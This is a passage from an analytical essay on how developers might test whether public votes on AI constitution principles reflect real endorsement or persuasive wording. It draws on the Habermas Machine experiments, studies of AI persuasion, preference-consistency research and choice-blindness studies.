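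Voters also need a way to avoid taking a position. The 2023 ballot offered "Yes", "Unsure" and "No", and in the medical vote about 13% were unsure, roughly as many as said no. Some may have been torn after careful thought, while others may never have formed a view. Separate answers for "undecided" and "no opinion" would distinguish the two groups, and the developer should report both in full. Bell and colleagues asked which constitution a pluralistic community could more reasonably accept, and reported a 71% win rate for their grounded constitution, but that figure leaves out 16 ties. Just under half of all participants, 25 of 51, chose the grounded constitution.

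Each principle should appear on the ballot with the best reason for it and the best reason against it, in random order. Organisers can ask people who rejected the draft in earlier discussions to write the opposing reason, and check with them that the printed version is fair. Popularity is a poor way to choose this reason, because the people with most to lose from a principle may be few.

The most important addition is probably a plain statement of what people would give up under the principle. In the 2024 study, 96% to 98% of voters supported sets of aims and values for conversations about mental health, including the aim that the user "avoids impulsive actions". Konya and colleagues compare these figures with 76% for an earlier mental-health policy and suggest that people agree more easily on aims than on policies because they need not agree on what will work. But voters also give up very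 little by supporting aims of this kind. Experts, not the public, then wrote the rules for achieving them, including one against unsolicited advice on personal decisions. The near-unanimous vote cannot count as support for these rules, because a voter could support the aim and still want the assistant to tell a friend to leave a violent partner.

For the invented political principle, the ballot might look like this:

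1. **Principle.** "When asked about a contested political question, the assistant sets out the main positions fairly and recommends none."
2. **What it costs.** If you describe your views and ask which party to vote for, the assistant will not name one. It will also give a fair account of positions you may find repugnant, and the developer will decide which questions count as contested.
3. **Reason for.** One company's assistant should not influence millions of votes.
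4. **Reason against.** People with little time for politics may need a recommendation more than a summary.
5. **Vote.** Should the assistant follow this principle? Yes, no, undecided, or no opinion.
6. **Comparison.** Rank this principle against declining political questions and against giving an opinion labelled as such, or say that you have no preference.

Organisers could leave the second item off a random half of the ballots. If support is 82% without it and 61% with it, about a fifth of voters would approve the principle only when they aren't shown its drawbacks.

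## Why well-written text wins agreement

Even when a ballot lists what voters would give up under a principle, they still read the principle in its drafter's words. Language models write fluent, even-tempered prose, and some people may approve of a principle partly because it reads well. Wording can raise approval if it is easy to read, encourages agreement, leaves the meaning open, sounds authoritative, or includes arguments for the principle.

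### Five effects of wording

Processing fluency is how easy a text is to read and understand. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true or sensible. Psychologists usually demonstrate the effect by showing people short factual claims, some in hard-to-read print. People call the legible ones true slightly more often. Judging a rule for a chatbot is a different task, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. It probably matters most for people who have never thought about the question and have little else to judge by.

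Acquiescence doesn't depend on good writing, but it helps whoever writes the statement. Suppose that 10% of voters agree with anything and that 67% of the rest support a principle. Measured support is then

10 + 0.9 × 67 ≈ 70%,

which is just enough to meet a 70% threshold. If the ballot had proposed the opposite rule, the same 10% would have voted for that. Asking people to choose between two texts largely removes this advantage.

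Readers can interpret a vague principle differently. Suppose that 80% of voters approve the invented principle on contested political questions. Half of them think "contested" covers only elections and party policy, while the other half think it also covers vaccines and climate science. Only 40% of voters have then knowingly approved each interpretation. However, Dong and colleagues' findings suggest that vagueness may be a poor way to win votes.

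A text can also gain trust from its apparent source or tone. The phrase "Developed with leading experts" openly appeals to authority. A measured paragraph that mentions both sides is subtler. It suggests that someone impartial has already weighed them, and readers who believe this may not weigh the arguments themselves.

Finally, a principle can include a reason to accept it, as in "Because no company should sway an election, the assistant recommends no party." A voter who finds this reason convincing is responding to content, as people are meant to do in deliberation. The reason is a problem if it is false or if it is the only one she sees.

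### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A series of experiments at Google DeepMind shows how hard it is to tell these effects apart from real agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that drafts statements for small groups who disagree about politics. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and more than 5,000 people in the UK took part. The system works in four steps:

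1. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. Software counts the predicted rankings as votes and returns the winner. The counting rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.

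The researchers trained the smaller model on rankings by earlier participants. It gives each candidate a score r for each person, and the estimated probability that the person prefers candidate A to candidate B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A statement with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being preferred. The training also used people's ratings of how good the statements were, regardless of their own opinion, so the system learned partly to produce statements that people would rate as good.

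Participants ranked several of these winning statements and privately wrote criticisms of the top one. The machine used these to draft revised versions, which participants also ranked. They never spoke to one another. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers each person's support for a statement instead of asking them. People vote later, but only on statements that have already won a simulated election.

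### What participants and outside judges preferred

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly (odds ratio 1.36) and rated them higher for quality (1.54). The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts, without the round of criticism.

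Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the statements. The strongest result was that they found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They also found them less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. According to the paper's summary, however, outside judges rated the machine higher for "perceived fairness". That may refer to the item about the writer's own opinion, but someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the judges found the machine fairer to minorities.

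The researchers used a different measure to study minorities' influence. With software, they placed each opinion and each group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. This is good evidence that the machine did not simply side with the majority. It doesn't show whether the minority's particular objection survived, because a statement can be at the right point on the line without mentioning that objection.

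### How opinions moved afterwards

Participants gave their position on each question before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the experiment's three main rounds, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

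In a control condition, participants in another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement did not change. Something about the group statements, beyond exposure to other views, therefore increased agreement. The statements may have identified common ground that was hard to see in the separate opinions. They may also have been more persuasive than a few paragraphs that amateurs wrote in five minutes.

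An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the effect does not seem to depend on a machine writing the statement. But the winning human statements were probably among the better-written ones, so good prose could still have contributed.

Participants' own reports can be read in the same two ways. In 66.6% of discussions, they said the final group statement best expressed their current view, and in 33.3% they chose the opinion they had written themselves. Yet in 60.3% they said their view had not changed. Some people seem to have preferred the machine's wording to their own without noticing any change of mind. They may have felt it expressed their opinion better, or they may have accepted a slightly different opinion that was more smoothly worded.

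The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on several traits. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five. For example, agreement that the UK should reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Groups did not move more towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it, which is evidence against a simple political bias in the system. The assembly had no experts and no fact-finding stage, so the shifts reflect discussion through the machine more than learning about the subject.

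### Better representation or better prose

Groups may have preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators' because they captured everyone's view or because they were better written. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two sets of statements differed in content, style and length all at once.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, and longer statements got better ratings. Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length and still found stronger endorsement of the machine's statements. A similar adjustment for clarity would not show whether clear writing explains the preference, because a statement that captures a group's view well may seem clearer for that reason.

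The experiment that comes closest to an answer compared statements written by the same AI system. In most of the study, participants chose the revised statement over the first one about two-thirds of the time, perhaps only because they had put more work into it. To test this, the researchers recruited 50 new groups in which everyone wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the statements that participants then ranked. Participants still preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account, after adjustment for length. Because the system and the participants' effort were the same for both kinds of statement, neither a generally better style nor a wish to justify that effort explains the preference.

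This is fairly strong evidence that part of the approval came from better representation. It's not conclusive, because some participants may have criticised the wording, and the machine could have improved the prose in response as well as the content. The result also doesn't show how much of the machine's lead over human mediators came from style. A direct test would have the model rewrite the mediators' statements without changing their content, and let groups choose among all the versions.

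The main findings held in three rounds of the experiment and again in the assembly, but the same team ran them all. Most published replies question the interpretation rather than offer new data. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, whether the machine helps people resolve a disagreement or only find "a linguistic compromise". He also worries that people who regard a machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg make a related argument in a letter to *Science*. They argue that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices, such as how the system ranks statements, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Both concerns are that people may give statements more authority because a machine produced them, and the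 experiments did not isolate that effect.

Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises the idea of deliberation built into the machine for giving people a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipate such objections by accepting that someone may endorse a group statement because it seems the outcome of a fair process, without fully sharing its view. Such an endorsement is a reasonable basis for a group to move forward together, but a developer could not count it as endorsement of a principle's content.

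### How persuasive model-written text is

Models given the task of persuading can move opinion further than the machine, which had the task of finding common ground. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and rate it again. The conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, and nobody knew whether the other party was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, relative to a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further AI moved it. AI moved people by about 13 points.

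| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and been paid to research them. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant. In a separate study, AI also persuaded people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the canvassers did.

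AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it gives. AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Emphatic language did not explain the lead, because AI used fewer intensifying words than people did.

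Accuracy seemed to matter much less. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants' sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Organisers therefore can't rely on participants to notice a model's errors.

Most of these findings apply more to a chatbot that explains principles during deliberation than to the principles themselves. A 20-word principle has no room for 37 factual claims, so a ballot mostly lacks the strongest known source of AI's persuasiveness. A chatbot tutor has room for many claims and could have considerable influence. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, and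 many voters know little about rules for chatbots.

A conversation can change opinions without supplying more arguments. *Beyond argumentation*, a study of AI-led Socratic dialogue, found that people moderated their political positions because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. A tutor that asks questions may therefore need to push people towards a conclusion less, though its choice of questions could still steer them.

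Much of the persuasion wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A developer who holds a vote the day after participants talk to a persuasive chatbot could therefore record many endorsements that will not last. The small remaining effect suggests that some people had changed their minds and were not just trying to please the researchers.

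### Whether an AI label changes approval

Telling voters that a model wrote the text may do little to reduce its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Participants in the Habermas Machine study knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements and still endorsed them. But none of the experiments varied this information, so they don't show what people would have thought of the same text under a human name.

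An AI label could also lower approval for reasons unrelated to content. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) describe an "AI penalty" in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, and some people object in principle to computers drafting political ideas. Others may trust a machine more because they think it has no stake in the outcome, as Sætra worries. These reactions could cancel out, so unchanged overall support would not prove that the label affected no one. Developers should disclose that a model drafted the text because voters are entitled to know, but disclosure does not correct for persuasive wording.

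### When drafts compete for predicted approval

The risk grows when a developer generates many drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech most likely to sway the audience. Older voting methods could only pick the best option from a fixed list. Lazar and Manuali explain in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that a process using a language model can create new statements that it predicts will attract more support than any that people proposed. They want such models kept well away from formal democratic decisions but see a use for them in informal public debate.

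A procedure that selects for approval will select anything that raises it, including the wording. Suppose, as an invented example, that approval of the candidate drafts varies with a standard deviation of 4 points because of their content and 3 points because of their wording. If the two are independent, the total standard deviation is

√(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

If approval is normally distributed and predictions are perfect, the best of 16 drafts will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of almost 9 points. Content and wording contribute to this gain in proportion to their variances, 16 to 9, so about 5.7 points come from better content and 3.2 from more appealing wording.

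Suppose the developer has fixed a principle's content and asks only for different phrasings. The best of 16 phrasings will gain about 5.3 points of support, and the best of 1,000 about 9.7. A principle with 65% support could pass a 70% threshold through wording alone.

A vote among new people corrects for lucky scores and exposes any phrases that the prediction model overrated. It does not remove this gain, because the new voters read the same appealing words and respond to them as everyone else does.

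The Habermas Machine shows that selection of this kind works. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement. They also found evidence that their model, trained on people's ratings, did better than a prompted version of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such training teaches a model what people approve of, but ratings alone don't show whether people approve of the substance or the style.

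The machine had some protection, because participants criticised the winning statement and it then had to address their objections. A developer who runs only the simulated election lacks this protection. The problem may be worse in larger groups. Five people can often agree on something fairly specific, but a draft that must satisfy thousands may get the most support if it contains very little of substance.

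### Where clarity ends and undue influence begins

Defenders of model drafting can reply that good writing is a merit. People cannot endorse a principle they do not understand, and a clumsy draft can lose votes because readers think it requires something it doesn't. Clear wording also helps after the vote, since Clifford and colleagues found that better-worded principles made different ways of applying a constitution agree more often. If a model rewrites a confusing rule plainly and support rises, the higher figure may be the more accurate measure of what people think.

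This reply is right about changes that help readers see what a rule requires. Compare two rewordings of the invented political principle:

- "If you ask about a contested political question, the assistant will describe the main positions. It will not tell you which one is best, even if you ask."
- "The assistant respects your right to make up your own mind by presenting every side of political questions fairly."

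The first is plainer than the original and may well be less popular, because it spells out the refusal. The second sounds generous and probably wins more votes, because it appeals to the reader's independence and leaves out the part of the rule that some voters would dislike. But a reader could not tell from it whether the assistant will name a party when asked.

A reasonable test of new wording is whether it helps people predict what the assistant will do. If it does, any change in approval, up or down, reflects a better understanding of the rule. If approval rises while understanding stays the same or gets worse, the increase comes from the wording rather than the content. A developer could therefore choose the drafts that people understand best and measure approval only afterwards. It should prepare the rival texts with the same care, since a polished principle has an unfair advantage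 over a hastily written alternative.

Arguments inside the text are harder to classify. A true and relevant reason can help people judge a rule. But if the reason is in the principle itself, every voter sees it with the authority of the official text, while the best objection may appear further down the page or not at all. It is fairer to state only what the assistant will do in the principle and put the arguments in the paired reasons on the ballot.

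It also helps to ask whether voters would mind learning how the wording had affected them. A voter who said yes because a plainer sentence corrected her misreading would not mind. She might well object if she learned that the developer had tested 1,000 phrasings of the same rule and used the one that people like her were most likely to approve.

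## Testing whether people endorse the content or the wording

To find out whether a voter approved a principle's content or its wording, researchers can ask her again later, reword the rule, or ask about the opposite rule. If she approved the content, her answers should mostly stay consistent. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to the ratings that people give chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on such ratings. They argue that AI developers have put great effort into combining these ratings and very little into checking whether the raters had any preference to report.

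### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In each example, one person scored the same answer more than once.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | An opinion put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem balanced or evasive |
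| Measurement artefact | Misreading, or confusion about the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

They propose four tests of consistency to tell these kinds apart. Researchers can repeat a question later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the options, or check whether answers to related questions are consistent. For the invented principle on contested political questions, a related question might be whether the assistant may give its own opinion if the opinion is labeled as such. Someone who says yes to both the principle and this question has not decided what the assistant should do.

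Consistency tests cannot detect that people understand a word differently if each person sticks to one meaning. Voters who read "contested" differently, for instance, can each give the same answer every time while approving different rules. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews for this problem, along with statistical comparisons of how different groups answer the same items. Repeating or rewording a question will not expose acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with every statement, because a voter with this habit gives the same answer each time. Researchers can detect it only by asking her about a rule that conflicts with the one she approved.

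### How often people's ratings changed

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. On those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases (47 of 281). One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

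Three pairs are a narrow basis for a general figure, and the rate varied widely between them. It was 24.2% for the reactor requests, 22.2% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 5.0% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and suppressing its automatic shutdown. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline requests, on which judgements are probably less steady than usual.

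The average ratings for the two software questions were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, because individual changes cancelled out. More than a fifth of the raters had moved by over 30 points from one wording to the other. An experiment that showed each wording to different people would have found an effect of about one point and would not have detected these individual changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix suggests a lower figure. In simulated panels of five raters, the majority changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 requests when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to be the sum of the two comparisons.

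The more consistent half of raters also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, but how they measured inconsistency for this analysis may also explain the result. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as harm to children, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Requests on one theme can range from mild to serious, so a careful rater who scores them differently would look inconsistent, while one who gives every request on the theme 100 would look consistent.

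These findings all concern ratings of requests and chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to the principles behind constitutional AI but did not test any. The problem could be worse for principles, because they are more abstract than a reply to "Hello". It could also be milder, because someone voting on a dozen clauses after a day of discussion has a better basis for judgment than someone rating 150 requests in a row. A 30-point change on a 100-point scale would also not necessarily change a yes vote to a no.

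The split between the four kinds of answer is also hard to carry over to principles. Of 44 cases in which someone gave the same PRISM answer clearly different scores, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. As a result, nearly all the non-attitudes concerned greetings and facts, and none of the four cases involving moral or political values was classified as one. Unstable answers about principles would probably count as constructed preferences, which can still be some evidence of what a person cares about.

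### Rewording and reversing the principle

An experiment can measure the effects of content and wording separately. Researchers write a political principle and its opposite, each in polished and in plain language, and show each voter one of the four texts at random. They ask every voter, "Should the assistant follow this rule?"

| | Polished wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "On contested political questions, the assistant lays out the main positions fairly and trusts you to choose, without recommending one." **82%** | "If you ask about a contested political question, the assistant describes the main positions fairly. It does not recommend one." **76%** |
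| Opposite | "On contested political questions, the assistant lays out the main positions fairly and offers you the benefit of a candid recommendation." **58%** | "If you ask about a contested political question, the assistant describes the main positions fairly. It then recommends one." **41%** |

The average effect of content is the gap between the principle and its opposite, averaged over the two styles:

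[(82 − 58) + (76 − 41)] / 2 = 29.5 points.

The average effect of style is the gap between polished and plain wording, averaged over the two rules:

[(82 − 76) + (58 − 41)] / 2 = 11.5 points.

Content matters more than style here, and the principle would pass a 70% threshold in either wording. But voters distinguish the principle from its opposite better in plain language, because polish adds 17 points to the opposite rule and only 6 to the principle, narrowing the gap from 35 points to 24.

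The experiment also shows how many people would accept both rules, even though no voter saw more than one. Because the researchers assigned the texts at random, each figure estimates what the whole public would say about that text. If 82% would accept the polished principle and 58% the polished opposite, at least

82 + 58 − 100 = 40%

would accept both. For the plain versions the minimum is

76 + 41 − 100 = 17%.

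An assistant cannot both recommend a position and recommend none, so people who would accept both rules have not chosen one over the other. Some may be content with either, while others may agree with whatever they read or like the wording of both. Since 58% would accept the polished opposite, at most 42% of the public would accept the polished principle and reject its opposite. With plain wording the maximum is 59%. A developer who reported only the 82% would therefore give a very misleading impression of how many people had taken a side.

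The 6-point effect on the principle itself is the hardest to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. With 82% and 76%, this is 7.84 × 0.33 / 0.0036, or about 720 per group and 2,880 in all. The average style effect of 11.5 points would need only about 120 per group. A developer with a small budget might therefore measure only the average, but it would then learn little about how much the wording had helped the principle it actually plans to use.

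The two wordings of each rule must require the same thing, or a difference in support may reflect content rather than wording. To check this, researchers can show each text to a few dozen other people, ask what the assistant would do, and keep only the pairs that lead to the same predictions. They should also use several polished and several plain versions by different writers, because with only one of each, a single phrase such as "trusts you to choose" could produce the whole effect.

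Like any rival text, the opposite rule should be one that some people seriously defend, because a weak one would exaggerate how much content affects endorsement.

### Asking the same people again

An experiment with separate groups can miss individual changes that cancel out, as the software questions showed, so researchers also need to ask some people twice. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that the same people's answers to several political questions, given months apart, were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion on those questions.

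Repeat agreement is easy to overrate when most people say yes. Suppose that 80% support a principle in both waves of a survey. If everyone answered at random with an 80% chance of saying yes, the share giving the same answer twice would be

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

A developer who reports that 70% of people gave the same answer both times has found almost no stability in their answers. The table compares that result with chance and with a much better result. All the figures are invented.

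| Answers in the two waves | Chance alone | 70% agreement | 92% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, then yes | 64% | 65% | 76% |
| Yes, then no | 16% | 15% | 4% |
| No, then yes | 16% | 15% | 4% |
| No, then no | 4% | 5% | 16% |

With 70% agreement, 81% of the people who first said yes say yes the second time, but so do 75% of those who first said no, so the first answer barely helps predict the second. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the improvement over chance agreement by the largest improvement possible. Chance agreement here is 68%, so kappa is (70 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 6%, for the weak result and 75% for the strong one. The developer should report kappa, or the full table, beside the raw agreement.

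Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a gap of one to two weeks for their most thorough retests. That is long enough for people to forget some of their answers, but showing that endorsement lasts also requires another retest several months later. They estimate that researchers need at least 15 to 20 repeated items to judge one person's consistency. Retesting a short constitution can therefore estimate how stable opinion is across the sample, but it cannot reliably identify which voters have stable views.

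Even if researchers could identify the unstable voters, removing them would be a mistake, because a developer's claim about public support covers everyone in the population, including people with no settled view. If a third of adults have no settled view, the developer should say so instead of reporting the support of the other two-thirds as the public's. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes from training data or giving them less weight. That may make sense for training a model, though they leave open whether it improves the result.

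Researchers can combine the retest with a change of wording. In the second wave, a random half of the participants see the original text and the other half see the plain version. If 88% of those who see the original text again repeat their answer, but only 79% of those who see the plain version do (invented figures), the change of wording accounts for the 9-point difference. The other changed answers come from the passage of time, carelessness, or second thoughts. This design can detect when the wording moves people in opposite directions, which the experiment with four separate groups cannot do.

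### Asking people to explain the principle

People often believe they understand a rule until they have to explain it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked 198 Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood six policies, such as raising the retirement age. Each participant then explained step by step how two of the policies work. Afterward, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

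Fernbach and colleagues also found that explaining how a policy works made people's positions on it more moderate. Among the 87 who had stated a position beforehand, the average distance from the middle of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28 points. In a second experiment, participants who listed reasons for their position instead of explaining the policy did not become more moderate. This suggested that an easy way to test a principle is to have voters explain it and see whether their support weakens.

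Later studies undermine the idea that explaining a policy moderates people's views. In three replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants, *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) again found that people felt they understood less after explaining, but their positions did not become more moderate. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) found more extreme positions among those who explained the policy, in a study of 5,139 people in Hong Kong. However, in *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times*, people whose sense of understanding fell further also moderated their views more, though this correlation does not show that explaining caused the change. The loss of confidence looks reliable, as *Is political extremism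 supported by an illusion of understanding?* (Sloman and Vives, 2022) also notes, but the effect on opinions does not.

Asking people to explain a principle is therefore more useful for testing their understanding than their conviction. A voter who says the assistant would name the party closest to a user's views has misunderstood the political principle, so she has not endorsed what it requires, though she might once she understood it. Her support can still count if she explains only vaguely how the assistant recognises a contested question, because she may simply believe that no company should influence votes, and that belief does not depend on knowing how the software works.

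Researchers should measure support before asking people why they agree. Crawford and Ruscio confirmed the older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it. Asking for reasons first could therefore raise the support that the survey is meant to measure.

A simpler variant is to have voters restate the principle from memory in their own words. Coders who do not know how each person voted then check whether the restatement includes the refusal to recommend. If many supporters write only that the assistant "is fair about politics", they have probably responded to the agreeable half of the sentence. Some of them may have understood the refusal but thought it too obvious to mention, so researchers should then ask about it directly. An accurate restatement doesn't prove agreement either, because a person can remember a sentence without having thought about it.

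Researchers can also ask a new sample of people whether they endorse the accurate restatements, shown in place of the model's text. If support holds up when the rule appears in the plain words of a bus driver or a retired teacher, that support did not depend on the model's prose.

### Choice blindness

A more drastic test is to show people a false record of their answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a Swedish park a paper survey with 12 statements. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated current issues such as state surveillance of email. When participants turned back to the first page, a hidden strip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of some statements but leaving the ratings in place. They then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

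Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice "choice blindness." People caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, so the principles' abstract language doesn't seem to explain the effect. Strong opinions gave only partial protection, since people missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an endpoint of the scale. The effect was larger in a survey during a Swedish election campaign. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that participants detected no more than 22% of altered answers, and that 92% accepted an altered overall political score.

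Hall, Johansson and Strandberg argue against concluding that these people had no real opinions, because that would mean about half the population had no attitude to some of the most visible issues in Swedish public debate. People may also miss a reversal because they trust a form they have just filled in. In the 2025 study *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants' pupils widened when the researchers had switched their choice, whether or not they reported the switch. Some of them may have noticed that something was wrong and hesitated to say so.

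If a voter didn't notice that the political principle had been reversed, that would show she can defend either rule when she believes it is hers. A developer should therefore be wary of treating her fluent reasons as evidence of endorsement. But it wouldn't show that she would be equally happy with an assistant that recommended parties.

The test can also change the opinions it measures. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that false feedback about people's earlier answers, together with the reasons they made up to explain the false answers, could shift their views for some time. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used the method to shift religious attitudes. Because the test involves deceiving participants, researchers should reserve it for a small separate sample, explain this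 to them afterwards, and never count their answers in the vote. Most developers can learn enough from the reversed text in the two-by-two experiment, which involves no deception.

### Counter-arguments and "no opinion"

Researchers can also give supporters the best argument against the principle and ask them again. Suppose support falls from 82% to 70% after voters read that people with little time for politics may need a recommendation. Some of those who switched may never have considered this, while others may go along with whatever they read last. To tell these groups apart, researchers should give a random half of the sample an argument against the principle and the other half an equally good argument for it. If opponents switch to yes as readily as supporters switch to no, both sides hold their opinions weakly. If mainly supporters switch, the argument against the principle probably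 either raises a point many of them had missed or is better written. Researchers should therefore match the two arguments as carefully as the two wordings.

The researchers should also ask voters again months later. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of a conversation with AI had disappeared by then, so an immediate drop in endorsement may overstate an objection's lasting effect. A voter whose answer doesn't change may have only skimmed the objection, which a question about its content would reveal.

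The "no opinion" answer proposed for the ballot is also the simplest check on non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Researchers can measure this effect by including a "no opinion" option on a random half of the ballots. In an invented example, 82% vote yes and 18% no without the option, while 57% vote yes, 13% no and 30% "no opinion" with it. Support is still about 81% among people who take a side, but almost a third of the public has neither endorsed nor rejected anything.

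The option also gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Some of the 30% may have had a view they did not want to share or could not be bothered to work out. Researchers can ask them which way they lean, then ask again later. If their leanings are stable, the option hid real opinions. If the two answers match about as often as they would by chance, these people had no real opinion to hide.

### When a change of mind is learning

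All these tests treat a changed answer as evidence that the original endorsement was unstable. But a person may change her answer because she now understands the rule better, which deliberation is meant to make possible, so treating every change as instability would count against the most attentive participants.

The direction of the changes can help explain why people changed their answers. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people change their answer between two waves. If 100 move in each direction, support stays the same, and those people seem to have answered almost at random. If 170 move from yes to no and only 30 the other way, support falls by 14 points, and something common to many voters probably caused it. They may have just discovered a drawback of the principle, or they may have read a slanted text.

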